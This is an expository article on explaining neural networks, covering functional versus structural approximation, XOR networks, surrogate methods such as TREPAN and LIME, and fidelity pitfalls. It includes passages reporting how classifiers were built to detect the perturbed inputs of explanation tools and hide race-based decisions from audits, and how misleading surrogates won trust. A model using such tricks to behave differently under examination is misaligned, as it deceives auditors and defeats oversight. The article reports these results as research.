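# Structural and Functional Approximation in Explaining Neural Networks

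## Two ways to explain a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small, similar calculations. To make a network classify images, translate text or play games, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, often millions of them, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody writes out the rules the network follows. People who want to explain a trained network can look for two kinds of simpler account. A *functional approximation* gives the same outputs as the network for the same inputs. It makes no claim about the steps in between, so even a perfect match leaves those steps unexplained. A *structural approximation* describes the internal steps by which the network produces its outputs.

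### Units, weights and layers

The elementary part of a network is the unit. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2024), Jurafsky and Martin describe a unit as a device that takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more constant, the bias. For inputs x1 to xn this gives

z = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn.

The unit then applies a fixed non-linear function to z, and the result is its activation. Perhaps the most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, if a unit with ReLU has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0, the inputs 1 and 0 give z = 1 and an activation of 1, while the inputs 0 and 1 give z = −1 and an activation of 0.

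A network's units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the result, and any layers between them are hidden layers. In a feedforward network, the simplest type, values pass only forward, from each layer to the next. For any one input, a layer's activation vector is the list of all its units' activations. It is often useful to think of this vector as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so two units give a point on a plane and a thousand units give a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

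Training sets the weights and biases. The entry on *Connectionism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the most widely used method, backpropagation. The weights start at random values. The procedure feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired output, and shifts every weight slightly to bring the two closer. It typically repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. This basic form of training compares only outputs, so nothing in it favours internal steps that a person could follow, or one set of steps over another that gives the same output.

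### Why a list of weights is not enough

Anyone with access to a trained network can read every weight and compute every activation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, accept that this is a complete description, but say that neither they nor anyone they knew could use it to explain how a network tells a cat from a dog. In their view, the description isn't compact enough. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses, and anyone who knows those rules understands how to play. Lillicrap and Kording knew of no comparably short set of rules for Go. They thought any small set would leave out much that matters to good play, and they expected the same of networks with broad abilities. If so, an account short enough to grasp will always omit something, and we have to ask what it omits.

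*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the same predicament in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute from their internals. Researchers there can measure everything exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any value at will, which biologists cannot do with a cell. Yet they understand each part without understanding the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi locate this gap using three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level concerns how that procedure is physically realised. Researchers have little left to learn about the implementation level, where the weights belong, but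 they still lack the algorithm.

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that the list does explain the network. Its example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Someone could deduce the network's verdict on an image from all its weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the image goes to the most probable class. Deduction from laws and particular facts is a standard philosophical model of scientific explanation, and a very long deduction is still a deduction. Its length makes the explanation harder to understand, but understanding depends partly on the reader.

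This is a reasonable point about the word "explanation", but Erasmus and colleagues grant that most readers could do nothing with such a list. They call turning an explanation into a more understandable one "interpretation". Functional and structural approximation are two ways of doing that, whether or not we call the original list an explanation.

### Two networks that compute XOR

The difference between the two kinds of explanation is easiest to see in a network small enough to check by hand. XOR, short for "exclusive or", takes two binary inputs and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single weighted sum cannot compute it. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (Freedman, 2019) gives a short proof. If the output is w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3, the input (0, 0) must give 0, so w3 = 0. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) must each give 1, so w2 = 1 and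 w1 = 1. But then (1, 1) gives 2, where XOR requires 0. A network for XOR therefore needs a hidden layer, and two hidden units are enough.

Network A has the hidden units and output

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y = h1 + h2.

Network B has

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), y = h1 − 2·h2.

Both networks come from teaching materials. Network A appears in *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) as one of infinitely many solutions, and Jurafsky and Martin take Network B from an earlier textbook. The table gives the hidden values and outputs for all four inputs.

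| x1 | x2 | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two output columns are identical, so one truth table describes both networks, but the hidden columns differ. Network A compares its inputs. Its unit h1 holds the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, and h2 holds the amount by which x2 exceeds x1. Their sum is the size of the difference, which is 0 when the inputs are equal. Network B counts the ones in its inputs and holds the count in h1. Its unit h2 stays at 0 until the count exceeds 1, and the output unit subtracts twice h2 from h1, which brings a count of 2 down to 0.

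The activation vectors confirm this. In Network A, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same vector, because comparing two zeros gives the same result as comparing two ones. In Network B, they produce different vectors, but (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same one, because the count is the same whichever input is 1. Researchers use cluster analysis of hidden activations to look for such groupings in networks too large to tabulate.

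Training produces similar variety, so the example's point does not depend on hand-picked weights, such as those Jurafsky and Martin say they stipulated. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six distinct solutions. These fell into two families that both solve XOR but compute different functions when inputs can take values other than 0 and 1.

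### What each account has to be true of

The truth table of XOR is a functional approximation of both Network A and Network B, so it would remain correct if one network replaced the other. The statement "this network compares its two inputs and returns 1 if they differ" can be either a functional or a structural approximation, depending on how it is read. As a way to predict outputs, it is right about both networks in all four cases. As an account of the internal steps, it is true of A but false of B, which contains no comparison between x1 and x2. A functional approximation can be wrong only about a network's outputs, while a structural approximation can also be wrong about the mechanism, meaning the network's internal parts, what each of them does, and how together they produce the output.

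Both are approximations because both leave out detail. The truth table omits the hidden units and every input other than the four it lists. The networks also accept fractions, and their outputs can differ on these. On the input (0.75, 0.5), Network A returns 0.25 and Network B returns 0.75. A functional approximation is therefore reliable only over the range of inputs on which it has been checked, and researchers report its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network, relative to a stated range.

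A structural approximation omits details of the mechanism. "Network B counts its inputs" is true, but it leaves out the second hidden unit and the factor of 2. "Network B adds its inputs and subtracts twice any excess over one" is also true and more detailed. Neither description includes the order in which the processor carries out the additions. Because more detail can always be added, a claim about mechanism needs a stated level of detail and is true or false at that level.

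A functional approximation can match a network's output for every input, not just the four XOR inputs, and still not describe the network's steps. Freedman shows that XOR extends to values between 0 and 1 through the formula x1 + x2 − 2·AND(x1, x2), where AND is any of several extensions of the ordinary logical "and". If AND returns the smaller input, the formula equals the absolute difference between the inputs, which is Network A's output for every pair of numbers. Yet no unit in Network A computes the sum of the inputs or the smaller of them. If AND instead returns the amount by which the sum exceeds 1, or 0 when it does not, the formula gives Network B's output for all inputs between 0 and 1. It also describes Network B's steps, since h1 is the sum and h2 is the AND.

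For networks of practical size, researchers have proposed more general standards of success. Erasmus and colleagues write the network as a function f(x) and the simpler account as a function g(x), and they require only that the two have similar outputs by some measure, such as the squared difference between f(x) and g(x) summed over the inputs. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter definition, an explanation fits a network to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer closely match the network's activations over a given distribution of data. Network A, offered as an explanation of Network B, matches its outputs on all four binary inputs but matches its hidden values only on (0, 0) and (1, 0). Someone who checked the hidden values on only those two inputs would find no mismatch. This is one reason researchers not only observe activations but also intervene, changing internal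 values while the network runs to see what happens to the output.

### The names and their rivals

"Functional approximation" and "structural approximation" are not settled terms. The nearest established pair comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who use *behavioural faithfulness* for an explanation that produces the same outputs as the network, and *explanatory faithfulness* for one whose steps also match the network's internal mechanisms. Erasmus and colleagues draw a different distinction, between *approximative* and *isomorphic* interpretation. On their account, a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs moves from approximation towards isomorphism as it becomes more accurate. Networks A and B give reason for caution about this, at least when the aim is to learn the mechanism, because they already agree on every binary input but compute their outputs through different steps.

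The most confusing overlap in terminology is with Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Creel uses "functional transparency" to mean knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, and "structural transparency" to mean knowledge of how the program's code realises that algorithm. Knowing that Network A compares and Network B counts would be functional transparency in Creel's sense, although it is a structural approximation in the sense used above. Creel notes that "functional" can mean many things.

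A structural approximation concerns the steps of a network's computation, although the word "structural" may suggest a wiring diagram. Networks A and B have the same wiring, with two inputs feeding two hidden units and both hidden units feeding one output, but their weights and biases differ, and so their units compute different things. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of small networks trained on XOR, requires a mechanistic explanation to identify both the algorithm the network uses and where in the network each step takes place. Many algorithms are possible even for so simple a function, and the study's enumeration of small logical formulas found 56 that compute XOR. The 'what' part is answered by "Network A compares its inputs". To locate the steps, one must add that h1 carries any excess of x1 over x2, h2 carries any excess of x2 over x1, and the output unit adds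 them.

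## Reproducing behaviour with a simpler model

The truth table of XOR is short enough to write out by hand, but for larger networks, researchers usually obtain a functional approximation by training a second, simpler model, called a surrogate model, to imitate the network. They choose a class of models that people can read, such as small decision trees or weighted sums of a few inputs. They run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and fit the simple model to those outputs instead of to the correct answers. Then they run both models on new inputs and measure how closely the outputs agree.

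This agreement is the surrogate's fidelity, and Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, gives one formula for it and another for accuracy. Write N(x) for the network's output on an input x, S(x) for the surrogate's output, and T(x) for the correct answer. Then, for inputs x from a test set,

fidelity = 1 − P(S(x) ≠ N(x)),

accuracy = 1 − P(S(x) ≠ T(x)).

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it matches the network, which can differ from its accuracy, or how often it is correct. If a network classifies a harmless mole as cancer, a surrogate that makes the same mistake has higher fidelity but lower accuracy than one that classifies the mole correctly. When the outputs are probabilities, researchers average the size of the disagreement instead of counting mismatches. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for instance, reports the root mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities on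 50,000 synthetic inputs around the input being explained.

### TREPAN: one tree for the whole network

A global surrogate imitates a network over all its inputs. An early and influential example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN produces a decision tree, a series of tests on the input that ends in a class.

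TREPAN begins by running the network on every training example and keeping the network's answers as labels. The tree starts as a single node, and the algorithm repeatedly splits whichever node offers the most room for improvement. It scores each node as

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that 20% of inputs reach, with fidelity of 0.7, scores 0.06. One that 5% of inputs reach, with fidelity of 0.5, scores 0.025, so TREPAN splits the busier node first although the tree does better there.

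An ordinary tree-learning algorithm chooses each split using only the training examples that reach the node, and few reach nodes deep in the tree. TREPAN can generate more by drawing random values for each feature, subject to the conditions on the path to the node, and running the network on the result. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before every split. It picks the single test that best separates the classes and then tries to extend it into an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". A node becomes a leaf when, with high probability, nearly all the inputs that reach it belong to one class. The user also caps the size of the tree, which was limited to 15 internal nodes in these experiments.

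Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks, using networks with at most one hidden layer. The table compares TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns directly from the data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes (TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
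| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The trees are small, and on all four tasks they classify more accurately than C4.5's, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. In the promoter row, the tree's accuracy is higher than its fidelity, meaning that it is right more often than it agrees with the network. This task has two classes, so when the tree and network disagree, exactly one is right. They disagree on 14.3% of cases, and the network's accuracy is 3 points higher than the tree's, so the network alone is right on about 8.65% of cases and the tree alone on about 5.65%.

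### LIME: a weighted sum around one input

A decision tree with a dozen tests is too simple to match a large image classifier on every input, so a local surrogate approximates the network only near a single input. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

Suppose a network assigns a photograph to the class "electric guitar". LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy and records the probability of "electric guitar". Each copy gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original,

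π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where D is a distance between the original x and the copy z, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. LIME then looks for a linear model g, a weighted sum over the patches, that makes

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

as small as possible. Here f(z) is the network's probability for the copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches remain. So that people can read the result, LIME allows only a few patches, often ten or fewer, to have non-zero weights. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

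Ribeiro and colleagues describe three limits of explaining a network with a simple model fitted around one input. A selection of image patches cannot reveal that a network recognises "retro" photographs by their sepia tint. A weighted sum will fit poorly if the network's output is highly nonlinear even close to the chosen input. Local fidelity also does not imply global fidelity, because a feature that matters for one input may be irrelevant to most others.

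### Where these methods stand in the literature

Researchers have extracted readable rules from neural networks since the late 1980s. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorts the methods by how much of the network's interior they use, and *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) defines the three categories in current terms. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit and then combine them. Eclectic methods examine the units but extract rules that run directly from inputs to outputs. TREPAN is pedagogical, and LIME, published two decades later, works on the same principle.

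Decompositional methods start from a network's weights, but they often produce functional rather than structural approximations. *Explanation from Neural Networks* (Corbett-Clark, 1998) describes a typical example, Fu's KT algorithm. KT finds the combinations of inputs that switch each hidden unit on, gives each unit a temporary symbol, and writes rules in terms of those symbols. It then substitutes the symbols away, which leaves rules from inputs to outputs. It also drops conditions from the rules until accuracy on the training data changes significantly. The final rules are a functional approximation because they make no claim about the hidden units.

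### Fidelity or accuracy

The 1995 survey proposed judging extracted rules by their fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility together. Zhou pointed out that the first two conflict. When the network gets a test case wrong, the rules must either reproduce the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy, so when extracted rules are more accurate than the network, as several researchers had observed, raising their fidelity to 100% would make them less accurate.

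Zhou proposes choosing between accuracy and fidelity according to what the rules are for. The goal should be accuracy alone if the rules will replace the network as a readable classifier, and fidelity alone if they are meant to help someone understand the network, since rules that correct the network's mistakes also hide them. This seems right, but Zhou describes the second aim as understanding the network's "working mechanism", and the fidelity in Zhou's formula compares only outputs. Rules can match the network's outputs without sharing its mechanism.

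A third use of surrogates is to gain insight into the data, which high fidelity does not guarantee either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to networks that predict numbers, using both synthetic and real data. High-fidelity surrogates often failed to reproduce the network's predictive gain over simpler models, and several did worse than linear models trained directly on the data. A surrogate can reproduce most of the variation in a network's outputs but miss the small part that makes the network more accurate than simpler models.

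### What a fidelity score needs beside it

Fidelity is measured over a stated distribution of inputs, and it can vary a good deal from one part of that distribution to another. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points and chose 50 locations where it was almost undecided. Around each one, Burger fitted a local surrogate to 3,000 random points and tested it on 4,500 others. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.1094 close to the chosen location. Only 4.3% of the test points lay in this inner region, so its larger error had little effect on the overall figure. The gap may be smaller elsewhere, because undecided locations are hard for a surrogate, but people tend to want explanations for these cases.

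The distribution matters even more when a surrogate replaces the original and its outputs affect what happens next. Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* describes an earlier experiment with decision trees that imitated car-driving programs. The largest trees matched the original on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Any small difference in steering takes the car into situations that the original program never encountered, and that are therefore missing from a test set recorded from it.

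A score also needs a baseline. Suppose a network that screens applications outputs "no" for 95% of them. A rule that always outputs "no" has 95% fidelity and takes no account of the applicant. A surrogate with 96% fidelity sounds excellent, but it has removed only one fifth of the constant rule's disagreements. Burger turns this comparison into a score,

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement / baseline's disagreement),

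which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a surrogate no better than the baseline, and negative for a worse one. In the screening example it gives 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. Burger's local surrogates, measured against a constant probability, averaged 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.258 near the chosen location.

High average fidelity can hide poor fidelity within a group of people. A surrogate with 97% fidelity on 10,000 cases disagrees with the network on 300 of them. If those 300 all belong to one group of 500, fidelity is 40% in that group and 100% for the other 9,500 cases. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes computing fidelity separately for each class as a precaution for unbalanced data. This exposes the constant rule, which scores 100% on the "no" outputs and 0% on the "yes" outputs. A group defined by age or postcode needs its own check, since it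 may include cases from more than one class.

Finally, the surrogate has to be small enough to read, and a faithful one can be too large. Corbett-Clark reports that Sebastian Thrun extracted rules guaranteed to match a network that judged the height of a robot arm's tip from five inputs. Ten rules covered 30.2% of the space within the arm's reach, but covering 84.4% took 10,000 rules.

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of when a small tree exists. It considers decision trees built from a fixed set of simple tests and proves that every two-class classifier falls into one of three cases. Its example is a classifier that picks out the points inside a disk.

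- If the tests are vertical lines only, no tree comes arbitrarily close to the disk for every distribution of points.
- With lines at any angle, some tree always comes as close as desired, but the number of tests it needs has no general limit, because the points may crowd around the edge.
- If no points fall in a narrow band around the edge, one fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

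The theorem guarantees constant depth in the last case, but the constant may be large, and the theorem doesn't cover how hard the tree is to find.

### Experiments in which surrogates misled

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a high-fidelity surrogate could persuade people to trust a classifier they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which facts a bail decision should and should not use. The students said it should use previous jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a classifier that did the opposite. They made it a readable set of rules so that they could show people the classifier as well as the surrogates. Each of 41 students saw either the classifier or one of three surrogates, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough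 to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per row, the percentages are rough, but the difference between one in ten and seven or more in ten is hard to attribute to chance. Fidelity hardly varied, but the rules differed in whether they included race and gender, and the students' written reasons confirm that this drove their answers. A warning that the explanations were correlational and not causal made no visible difference.

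A surrogate can leave out race and keep its fidelity because other features carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that the match can even be perfect. Suppose two features, a and b, are always equal in the data, and the classifier outputs 1 when b is at least 0. A surrogate that tests a instead has 100% fidelity. The two models differ only on inputs that never occur in the data, such as a = 1 and b = −1, where the surrogate outputs 1 and the classifier outputs 0. To find out whether a model uses race, one therefore has to change race alone and run the model again. This still tests behaviour, but on inputs outside the distribution on which people normally measure fidelity. When students could use an interactive tool to ask how the classifier treated different races, the share who trusted it fell to one in six.

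SHAP is a method related to LIME that divides the difference between a prediction and an average prediction among the features. Both methods run the model on artificially altered inputs, which often look quite unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this difference by building a classifier with a detector trained to tell real cases from altered ones. The classifier applied a rule based purely on race or gender to real cases and a harmless rule to altered ones, so LIME and SHAP mostly ran the harmless rule.

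They tested this attack on 6,172 defendants from Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. With a single decoy feature in the harmless rule, LIME ranked the decoy first for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants. On real cases, the classifier always gave the same output as the discriminatory rule. The attack worked less well against SHAP. It displaced race or gender from first place in 84% to 100% of cases with one decoy, but in only 67% and 71% of cases on the two datasets where they tried two decoys. The classifiers built to fool SHAP matched the discriminatory rule on only 75% to 91% of real cases, so part of the deception came from discriminating less consistently. None of these classifiers was a neural network, but that matters little because LIME and SHAP treat every model as a black box.

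An explanation can mislead even when no one intends it to, because two surrogates can reproduce a model about equally well but differ on which feature matters most. In another experiment, Burger fitted LIME surrogates to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, for 250 people in American census data. Burger varied only how the artificial inputs combined the features. The surrogates' average disagreement with the forest stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the feature with the largest weight changed for 16% to 20% of people. Redrawing the sample alone changed it for 8%. With LIME's own way of generating inputs, it changed for 90%, though fidelity was also clearly worse.

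A similar problem arises when researchers use one language model to learn about another. Companies keep the internals of many leading models private, so researchers may study an open model that gives similar answers instead. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models from four families on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured how well one model's confidence in "yes" predicted another's, using r², which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none. They then deleted one sentence at a time and compared how much each deletion shifted the models' confidence. The models agreed more closely in their predictions, with a median r² of 0.718, than in the effects of deletions, with a median of 0.451. For an open model standing in for a closed one, the figures were 0.669 and 0.404.

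Some of the agreement on predictions comes from the models' giving the same answers. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 within the questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 within those whose correct answer was "false". When both models in a pair answered correctly, the gap reversed, and they agreed more about the sentences than about their confidence. The raw comparison therefore overstates how much better models match on answers than on reasons. It still gives little support for inferring a closed model's reasons from an open model's. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which do not reveal the probabilities that the method needs.

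### What surrogates do well

Surrogates still have considerable practical advantages. They need little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest on a laptop in under three seconds, and a prediction of a large image network in about ten minutes. Surrogates also work without access to a model's internals. TREPAN needs only a model that returns an output for an input, so an outside auditor can use it even if the model's owner won't share its weights or activations.

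Surrogates can also correctly identify the features a model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review, so that the correct answer was known. On average, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words. This was an easy test, since the models were simple and not designed to deceive, but it shows that the failures above are not inevitable.

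The most persuasive evidence is that these explanations can help people notice errors they would otherwise miss. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 people ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the background, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same people answered twice, so a second look may account for some of the change, but probably not most of it.

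A local surrogate was enough to determine whether the classifier's output depended on the background. A surrogate is also enough for someone who only needs to predict a network's outputs on cases like those already tested, such as a lender estimating how many of next month's applications its network will reject. If the applicants change, the lender has to measure the surrogate's fidelity to the network again.

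## Why equal behaviour does not fix the mechanism

Even a surrogate with 100% fidelity does not show how a network reaches its outputs. The argument for this has four steps:

1. An account of how a network produces its outputs must be true of networks that work that way and false of networks that work another way.
2. Two networks can give the same output on every tested input and still work differently inside.
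3. When they do, the tested outputs fit an account of either mechanism equally well.
4. Agreement on the tested inputs therefore cannot show which account is true of a particular network.

Philosophers of science call this situation underdetermination, because the evidence leaves more than one account standing. Bayes' rule makes the third step precise. Let H1 and H2 be two accounts of the mechanism, and let E be the record of tested outputs. Then

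P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)].

If both accounts imply exactly the recorded outputs, their likelihood ratio is 1, so the test doesn't change the odds between them. The test may still be useful because it rules out every account that implies different outputs, but it gives no evidence for one remaining account over another.

Someone could reject the first step and hold, without contradiction, that there is nothing to know about a network beyond its outputs. But they would be giving up on structural approximation, rather than showing that a network's behaviour is enough to produce a structural approximation of it.

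### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished weak from strong equivalence for computer models of the mind in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. For example, a program that multiplies 36 by 999 by adding up 999 copies of 36 is weakly but not strongly equivalent to one that uses long multiplication, with one partial product per digit. Fidelity measures how close a surrogate comes to weak equivalence with a network.

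Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case, an imaginary machine that holds an hour's typed conversation just by searching a list. Its programmers have written down every conversation of that length in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When a person types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that line and types the line that follows. After the person replies, it finds a conversation that begins with those three lines, and so on. Its replies are as sensible as its programmers could make them. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

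Nobody could build this machine, because the number of possible conversations is far too large. Block's argument requires only that the machine is conceivable, but a critic may reasonably doubt that we can learn much about real machines from an impossible one. This doubt does not arise for small tasks, because a lookup table for them can be built. Adding two numbers on a clock face with 59 positions involves 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, so a table with that many rows can hold every answer, and looking one up requires no addition.

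### The XOR networks on other inputs

Network A compares its inputs, and Network B adds them. They agree on XOR's four binary inputs but can differ on others. At (0.5, 0.5), A returns 0 because the inputs are equal, and B returns 1 because they add up to 1. At (2, 0), A returns 2 and B returns 0.

More testing does not always expose the difference. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the two outputs is twice the distance from the input to the nearest edge of the unit square, so it is zero on the edges. A tester who always sets one input to 0 or 1 and varies the other could run a million tests without finding a disagreement.

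Other networks match A over a much wider range. Consider Network C, which has two hidden layers. The first computes

p = ReLU(x1 + x2), q = ReLU(x1), r = ReLU(x1 − x2),

the second computes

s = ReLU(p), m = ReLU(q − r),

and the output is s − 2m. For inputs of 0 or more, s is their sum and m is the smaller of them, so C carries out Freedman's formula, the sum minus twice the smaller input. It therefore always returns A's output, but by steps that A does not take. The two networks part only when an input is negative. At (−1, −2), for example, A returns 1 and C returns 0. If the inputs are quantities such as brightness or age, no real case will ever separate them.

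### Addition on a circle

The best-studied example in trained networks is addition modulo a prime number P, which means adding two numbers, dividing by P and keeping the remainder. Modulo 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on this task with P = 113. A transformer turns each input item into a list of numbers called an embedding, combines information from different items in an attention layer, and passes the result to an ordinary layer of hidden units. This network then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

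Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and activations and found that the network had learned to add with trigonometry. Adding hours on a clock works in the same way. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees, and five hours is a turn of 150 degrees. The total is 450 degrees, which is the same position as 90 degrees, or three o'clock. The network adds in four steps, with w = 2πk/P, where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle.

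1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The attention layer and the hidden units combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
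4. The network adds up these scores for several values of k.

The last step matters because a single circle separates the answers poorly. With P = 113, every value of k gives some wrong answer a score of cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's. Different values of k give these high scores to different wrong answers, so only the right answer scores highly on every circle. This network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

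The evidence for this account is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in the unit's value. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units' values with the formula's, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harmed the network's performance, whereas removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%.

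During training, the network also produced the same answers by two different mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got these right, but it failed on the other pairs until around the 10,000th pass through the training data, a delayed success known as grokking. Early on, the network got the training pairs right even without the five frequencies, so it must have memorised the answers, much as Block's machine stores its replies. Between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400, its answers to the same pairs came to depend on those frequencies. Its loss on the training pairs stayed flat during this period, so someone who tested only those pairs would not have noticed the change.

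### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this trigonometric algorithm the "clock" and describe a second algorithm for the same task. They trained transformers with P = 59, some with normal attention and others with constant attention, which only adds the two embeddings. The clock has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. Normal attention can do this, but a network with constant attention has no easy way to do it.

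Such a network can work with the midpoint of the two embeddings instead. If a and b sit on a circle at angles wa and wb, their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The pair in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference and sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre, and on which side. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer corresponds to two opposite wedges around its line, like slices of a pizza, and the network has to compute which wedges contain the midpoint.

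The midpoint gives half the angle that the network needs. To double it, the network can use the approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos(2t),

which takes absolute values but no multiplication. Absolute values are easy for ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the calculation Network A performs on x1 − x2. Zhong and colleagues found a more complicated version of this step in their trained networks. For a single circle, the two algorithms give each candidate c these scores:

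clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

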